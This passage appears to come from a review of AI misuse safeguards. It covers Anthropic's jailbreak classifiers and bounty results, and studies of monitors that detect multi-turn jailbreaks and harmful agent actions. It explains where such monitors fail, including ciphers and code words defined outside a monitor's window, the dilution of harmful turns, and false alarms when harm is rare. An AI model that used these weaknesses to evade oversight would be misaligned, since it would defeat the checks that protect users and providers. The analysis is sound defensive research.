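Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading criteria to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for strategies that answered only some of the questions. The practice material probably helped the testers, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes, so it is unclear whether the changes raised or lowered the rate. The choice of questions can also matter a great deal, since in the 2025 test over 30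 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

### Universal jailbreaks and outside experts

No tester in the bounty programme found a strategy that got the final system to answer all eight questions. This is encouraging, and it partly provides the test against adaptive attackers that CIFR lacked. But the testers attacked the probe and the classifier together, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work alone.

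The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final system is also weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. On the old system, testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would find about 1.1 in 198,000 queries on average, and would have a 32% chance of finding none even if the final system were no better than the old one.

The cascade shows why bounty results should be treated with caution. Testers in the programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a strategy that got answers to all eight questions. At the old rate of discovery, there would have been only a 4% chance of finding none. Yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report a similar expert attack on the final system,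 successful or not.

Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK government's AI Security Institute could still break the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies also described working with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers to find attacks and help fix them. The added time is useful protection because attackers with less skill or patience than the institute's researchers may give up.

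Anthropic otherwise controlled most of the evaluation. It wrote the rules, chose the questions, set the pass mark and built the grader. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes its bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 as invite-only. These choices don't make the results wrong, and the footnote about outside experts is unflattering to the company, but they do affect what counts as a failure. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their most successful testers had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers. The grader also compares how detailed answers are instead of checking whether the instructions would work. This matters because disguising a conversation can make a model much less accurate, as the GPQA scores showed.

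The results also apply only to CBRN weapons. Davies reported that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A user who plans a fraud in cipher may face weaker safeguards than these classifiers.

### Refusals and cost in production

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored conversations but didn't act on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

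Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model on 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system flagged. A better comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of separate input and output classifiers, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, making the drop about 32%. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute.

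The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of any system in the paper. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute Claude Opus 4 uses. A provider that can access its model's activations therefore has little financial reason to check replies without the requests.

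The low refusal rate depends on the domain and on how cautious the developer wants to be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict cybersecurity classifiers, which it says make the system fall back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in the first week, although it soon stopped doing so. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses as a precaution.

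However accurate a classifier is, it also has to be switched on and connected properly. In the 2025 red-teaming, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger failure, in which about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges without these filters. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

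According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic now also has Claude write a short safety assessment of its own conversations after it replies, and has used these assessments on a large share of its traffic since June 2026. On Fable 5, the assessments identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking messages, but the assessments only mark conversations for later review.

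Self-assessment could work well for codes, because the model can use whatever it decoded when it wrote its reply. But an attacker who has manipulated the reply may also have manipulated the assessment, much as a customer in CIFR could undermine a fine-tuned copy's judgement of its own inputs. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversations that both missed.

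## Experiments on detecting harm across a whole conversation

An exchange classifier can score each reply in the context of everything before it. Researchers have also tested several other ways to use earlier turns, mostly on conversations where users approach a harmful goal gradually or split it into requests that look harmless separately. A monitor for code words faces a similar problem, because the turn that matters may look harmless without an earlier one. Very few of the test conversations are in code, so these experiments mainly show how well monitors combine turns in ordinary language.

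Models become less safe in long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, and used Llama Guard 4 to judge the messages. Across three open models and two harmful requests, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. In the long conversations, Llama Guard generally rated the simulated user's messages safer over time even as the replies got worse, so checking only the user's side would have suggested that the danger was falling. The study used only two starting requests and one judge, and Salmani and Lewis caution that Llama Guard may have missed harmful intent that the simulated user expressed indirectly.

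### Four ways to combine turns

The simplest design is a sliding window. The monitor scores the last few turns together, moves forward by one turn and scores again, and the highest score counts for the whole conversation. With a window of *W* turns, this is

conversation score = max over *t* of *S*(turns *t* − *W* + 1 to *t*)

where *S* is any classifier that scores a piece of text. If *W* = 1, the monitor is an ordinary per-turn classifier. Windows have an obvious weakness with codes. If the user defines "umbrella" as "cake" in turn 2 and uses it in turn 12, no window of fewer than eleven turns contains both.

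A full-history monitor scores all the turns as one text, so it always has the definition. The computation required grows quickly with length, because language models usually compare every token with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens each, a total of 6,144 tokens, which requires about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network.

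Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a hierarchical model that avoids most of that computation. A first network processes each turn separately and summarizes it as a list of 768 numbers. A second network compares the summaries, so it can detect patterns such as a return to a topic that the chat model refused earlier. It can also look at individual words in any turn. Processing the 24 turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer, and the second network adds fewer than 200,000.

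A monitor can also keep a running state and update it after every turn. The one in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* combines three signals. Drift, *D*, is the distance in meaning between the user's original purpose and the current state of the conversation. Disclosure, *I*, measures how much sensitive detail the model has revealed about each person, organization or place. The third signal, *C*, rises when the model's refusals become less frequent over recent turns. After scaling all three to between 0 and 1, the basic version adds them up with fixed weights:

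risk = 0.35*D* + 0.45*I* + 0.20*C*

Suppose *D* = 0.2, *I* = 0.1 and *C* = 0.5 after four turns. The risk is 0.07 + 0.045 + 0.10, or about 0.22. If the values rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 by turn eight, the risk is about 0.53, above the suggested warning level of 0.45. The disclosure signal grows faster than the number of details revealed, because the researchers multiply the total sensitivity of the details the model has revealed about an entity by the square of the share revealed. If all the details are equally sensitive, revealing half of them gives 0.5 × 0.5², or an eighth of the maximum for that entity.

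The researchers also trained a small recurrent network, with about 52,000 parameters, to replace the fixed weights. It combines eight measurements from each turn with its own summary of the earlier turns. This step takes a fraction of a millisecond, but calculating the signals takes much longer. Their reference software recalculates the signals over the growing conversation, so the time per turn rose from 73 milliseconds in an 8-turn conversation to 1.7 seconds in a 128-turn one.

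### Whether more context helps

More context gives a monitor more evidence but also more irrelevant text. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) compares windows of a conversation with its full history, using GradSafe as the detector for both. Other researchers designed GradSafe for single prompts. It adds a short agreeing reply, such as "Sure", to the user's text and calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches the average direction for known harmful prompts.

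The harmful conversations were 537 human-written jailbreaks and 149 successful ones from Crescendo, an automated method that escalates gradually. For the harmless ones, Sheta and Masoudi used 2,000 WildChat conversations matched in length to the human-written jailbreaks. The detector scored only the user's turns. The table gives the AUC, also called AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

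| Text scored at once | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen 2.5 7B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Three turns | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Seven turns | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Full history | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

On Llama with human-written attacks, single turns worked best. At a false positive rate of 10%, they caught 51% of the attacks, compared with 32% for full history. The difference was larger in conversations with seven or more user turns, where the AUC was 0.86 for single turns and 0.74 for full history.

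Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to dilution. Suppose one harmful turn's gradient matches the harmful direction perfectly, so the turn scores 1 on its own. If three harmless turns add gradients of the same size in unrelated directions, the total scores 1/√4, or 0.5. With fifteen harmless turns, it scores 1/√16, or 0.25. Real gradients don't add up this neatly, but the example shows how joining turns can hide a harmful turn's signal.

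The order reversed on Qwen, where full history did best. But all the Qwen scores were close to chance, and the confidence intervals for one turn and full history overlap, so the reversal is weak evidence that context helped. Still, it means the dilution found on Llama may not be a general rule.

With Crescendo, every setting that joined turns ranked successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The user's messages in these attacks were formal and neutral, and the harmful content usually appeared in the model's replies, which the detector never received. Llama Guard 3 also scored below 0.5 when given only the user's turns. These results therefore support including the model's replies more than they support shortening the history.

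In another comparison, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that a monitor performed better with more context. The paper tested monitors on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some of the harmful conversations, the user had split a forbidden task into requests that each looked innocent. The monitor, a general-purpose model, rated each action the agent took. When it received only the agent's current message, its AUC was 0.90, and it caught 78% of the split tasks at a false positive rate of at most 10%. With the whole history, its AUC was 0.95 and it caught 94%.

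The two results probably conflict less than they seem, because the monitors use context differently. A language model that rates an action can give more weight to the earlier turns that explain it, while a gradient computed over the joined text mixes relevant and irrelevant turns.

An experiment with the hierarchical detector supports this explanation. Hu, Salih and colleagues replaced its second network with a plain average of the turn summaries and trained this version on the same data. The true positive rate fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Both versions received every turn up to the same limit, so the difference came from how they combined the turns. An average has much the same problem as a joined gradient, because one suspicious turn counts for little among twenty harmless ones.

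### How benchmarks can make a monitor look better

The hierarchical detector has the most impressive overall score of these designs. On 14,038 conversations, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 5.8%. But Hu, Salih and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, many from the same public collections as the test or from similar kinds of synthetic attack. They removed conversations that overlapped between training and test, which rules out simple memorization, but Claude had no comparable training for this test, and a detector may do worse on attacks unlike those it trained on.

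A monitor can also score well for reasons unrelated to harm. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tried to predict which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks would succeed. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how the conversation moved from one message to the next. A classifier using these measurements reached an AUC of 0.991, but most of that performance came from conversation length, because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones continued to the eight-turn limit.

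To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate the contribution of length by converting each AUC into a distance between the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.991 gives *d* ≈ 3.35, and 0.70 gives *d* ≈ 0.74. Since 0.74² is only about 5% of 3.35², length accounts for the other 95% of the squared distance. This assumes that the measurements follow bell curves and that length is independent of the rest, so it is a rough figure.

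The same study reports that Llama Guard 4 fell to chance, with an AUC of 0.49, when the researchers withheld the last two of the six turns. A classifier based on the path still had an AUC of 0.61 with only the first two turns. Every conversation in the test was an attack, and the task was to tell successful attacks from failed ones, so a classifier that correctly flagged every conversation as dangerous would also score 0.5. The result shows that Llama Guard couldn't predict from the early turns whether an attack would succeed. It doesn't show whether Llama Guard could detect the attacks, because the test included no harmless conversations.

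The choice of harmless conversations can matter more than length. Sheta and Masoudi first compared the human-written attacks with 183 polite synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. With a window of three turns, the AUC was 0.98, but it fell to 0.76 with real conversations from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The researchers kept WildChat conversations that contained jailbreak templates or other text that looked like an attack, because real traffic includes such text. A few of the false alarms may therefore have been justified, but most were not.

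*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* paired attacks with harmless conversations on the same subjects, all with eight user turns, to control for topic and length. In this test the simple weighted sum had an AUC of only 0.60. The disclosure signal was sometimes higher for harmless conversations than for attacks, because chats about historical figures such as Marie Curie mentioned more recognisable names than attacks on invented people did.

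The recurrent network did much better, with an AUC of 0.993. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword the templates behind the conversations, the score dropped to 0.829 because the network had partly learned the templates. A version they trained to ignore differences between types of attack scored 0.919 both before and after the rewording.

The researchers also left out one type of attack during training and tested the network on it. With two types left to train on, the average AUC was 0.38. With four, it rose to 0.63, but was still only 0.34 for attacks that split a request into fragments. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to rank the unfamiliar attacks as safer than harmless conversations. A monitor with no encoded conversations in its training data could make the same kind of mistake.

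The networks trained only on synthetic conversations ranked unfamiliar conversations well, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on 750 attacks written by people and 222 real harmless chats, each three turns long. But at the threshold chosen on synthetic data, the original network caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

The results were also sensitive to the threshold. For the version trained to ignore attack types, a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 ordinary conversations in another test, while 0.492 flagged none of them and still caught every synthetic attack. The researchers recommend 0.492 for real use. But they chose it using the same 1,000 conversations on which they report no false alarms, and a small change in the traffic could push many scores across the threshold.

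The running state was also no more accurate than a classifier that read the whole conversation. GPT-4o mini perfectly separated harmful from harmless conversations in the researchers' first synthetic set, and Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from the developers of Qwen, reached an AUC of 0.997 on the human-written attacks. However, the results also list a 100% false positive rate for Qwen3Guard when it catches 90% of those attacks, which is incompatible with that AUC, so the comparison needs rechecking. A better argument for a running state is that it can score the conversation after every turn without sending the full text to a large model.

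### Detecting when harm begins

A monitor may correctly flag a conversation only after the harm is done, for example when an agent has already sent stolen data to someone. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this and tested 17 monitor configurations. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including split tasks, conversations in which the agent receives a malicious instruction from an outside text such as an email, and harmless or refused versions for comparison.

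They define a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when the agent takes the action that achieves the overall goal. If *E* is the message where the window opens, *X* the message where it closes, and *t* the monitor's first flag, the monitor gets credit when

*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X*

At message 25 of the running example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A first flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late. The window for a timely first flag had a median length of ten messages for split tasks and two for malicious instructions from outside.

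The table shows four monitors that used the same language model. The middle three columns are for split tasks, and the two measures after the AUC are calculated with the false positive rate limited to 10%.

| What the monitor does | AUC, split tasks | Harmful tasks caught | First flag inside the window | AUC, outside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
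| Reads the history and rates the intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Reads the history and rates the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Extracts relevant passages, then rates them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The monitor that rated intent was the best at recognising split tasks, but its first flag fell inside the window only 17% of the time. Its accuracy was also close to chance when the instructions came from outside, where the user has done nothing wrong and the agent's action is the only harm. Extracting the relevant passages gave the best timing on split tasks, which is further evidence that selecting from the history works better than treating all of it alike.

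Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag leaves plenty of time to review a conversation, so it may be what a provider wants if nobody is waiting for the result. It's much worse if the flag stops an agent before it has done anything wrong. When Pramod and colleagues also counted flags up to four messages early as well timed, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined.

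The exact boundaries are also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the opening message for the split tasks, and a second model that labelled 40 of the same transcripts chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. The choice of thresholds, by contrast, inflated the timing results, because the researchers picked the ones that gave the best timing on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 points on average.

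Another test used conversations that were identical to the harmful ones until the agent refused. When the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun, most of the monitors that rated actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but a provider that wants to find users with harmful intentions might want these conversations flagged.

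### False alarms when harm is rare

All these percentages need care when a monitor checks many turns and harm is rare. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 turns is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

In a million such conversations, that is about 20,000 false alarms. To keep the rate at 0.1% per conversation, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.005% per turn. A sliding window would probably raise fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, because a monitor tends to make the same errors on windows that share turns. A monitor that gives one verdict per conversation avoids the accumulation only if it waits until the end. If it updates its score after every turn, the score could cross the threshold at any of the twenty turns.

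Now suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations with a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation. The harm rate is an assumption for the sake of the example. In 10 million conversations:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 flags (0.9%) are correct. A better detection rate would hardly change this, because catching all 100 would still leave more than 99% of flags wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or 9 in a million.

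Reported precision can therefore be misleading. In the test by Hu, Salih and colleagues, 95.9% of the hierarchical detector's flags were correct, but 42% of the conversations were jailbreaks. With the same error rates and 1 harmful conversation in 100,000, about 1 in 3,000 of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 scores because F1 includes precision, which changes with the share of harmful cases. Their limit of 10% false positives would be far too high for a public chatbot but could suit a small number of high-risk agents.

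A second monitor could remove most of the false flags. If it reviewed the 10,090 flagged conversations, caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because a harmless conversation that one monitor wrongly flags is probably hard for others to classify too.

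Most of these datasets are also too small to measure such low rates. Among the 2,000 WildChat conversations in the gradient study, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean two false alarms, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate by half. The AUC doesn't solve this problem, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no provider could use on ordinary traffic.

### Encoded dialogue in the test data

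Only one of these studies clearly includes encoded conversations.

| Study | Harmful conversations or attacks | Encoded dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Sheta and Masoudi | 537 written by people, 149 automated | Unclear: 156 carry the label "obfuscation" |
| Hu, Salih and colleagues | 5,856 | 111 with substituted words |
| *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* | 1,000 synthetic in the five-type version, 750 written by people | None described |
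| Ozmen and Majumdar | 7,525 | None described |
| Pramod and colleagues | Split tasks and outside instructions | None described |
| Salmani and Lewis | Long conversations from two harmful requests | None described |

The obfuscation label in the gradient study could cover encoded text, but it could equally mean vague wording. On the 156 conversations with this label, the AUC was 0.79 for single turns and 0.69 for windows of seven turns, much like the results for the whole set.

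The 111 encoded conversations in the hierarchical study are more relevant. In each, the user defined replacements for certain words, like the umbrella and the cake. These conversations make up 1.9% of the jailbreaks, and Hu, Salih and colleagues give no separate score for them. The detector missed about 460 jailbreaks, so it could have missed all 111 or caught every one and still had the same overall result. Its training data had no category for ciphers. The harmless conversations also had no cipher category, so even a high score on the 111 could mean that the detector had learned to flag odd vocabulary.

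The detector's input limits could also make coded conversations harder to classify. It keeps only the 24 most recent turns, so it would lose a definition from the start of a longer conversation. It also cuts off each turn after 256 tokens, and scrambled text takes more tokens than ordinary text of the same length.

Tests of gradual escalation are weak evidence of how well a monitor would handle a cipher. When a user escalates in plain English, every turn is readable, and the monitor has to recognise where the conversation is heading. If the turns are in a cipher that the monitor can't decode, twenty of them may be no more informative than one. The running-state signals would probably work badly too. Software that searches for names would miss enciphered ones, and a list of refusal phrases wouldn't match an enciphered refusal. A sudden change from English to cipher might register as drift,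 but so would a harmless puzzle. A provider could decode the messages before calculating the signals, but only for encodings that its software can handle.

The case for reading the whole conversation is stronger for code words, because the definition often appears in plain language and every later use depends on it. The monitor still has to connect each use to the definition. A monitor that averages the turns could miss a definition surrounded by ordinary messages, while one that can return to particular passages is more likely to find it.
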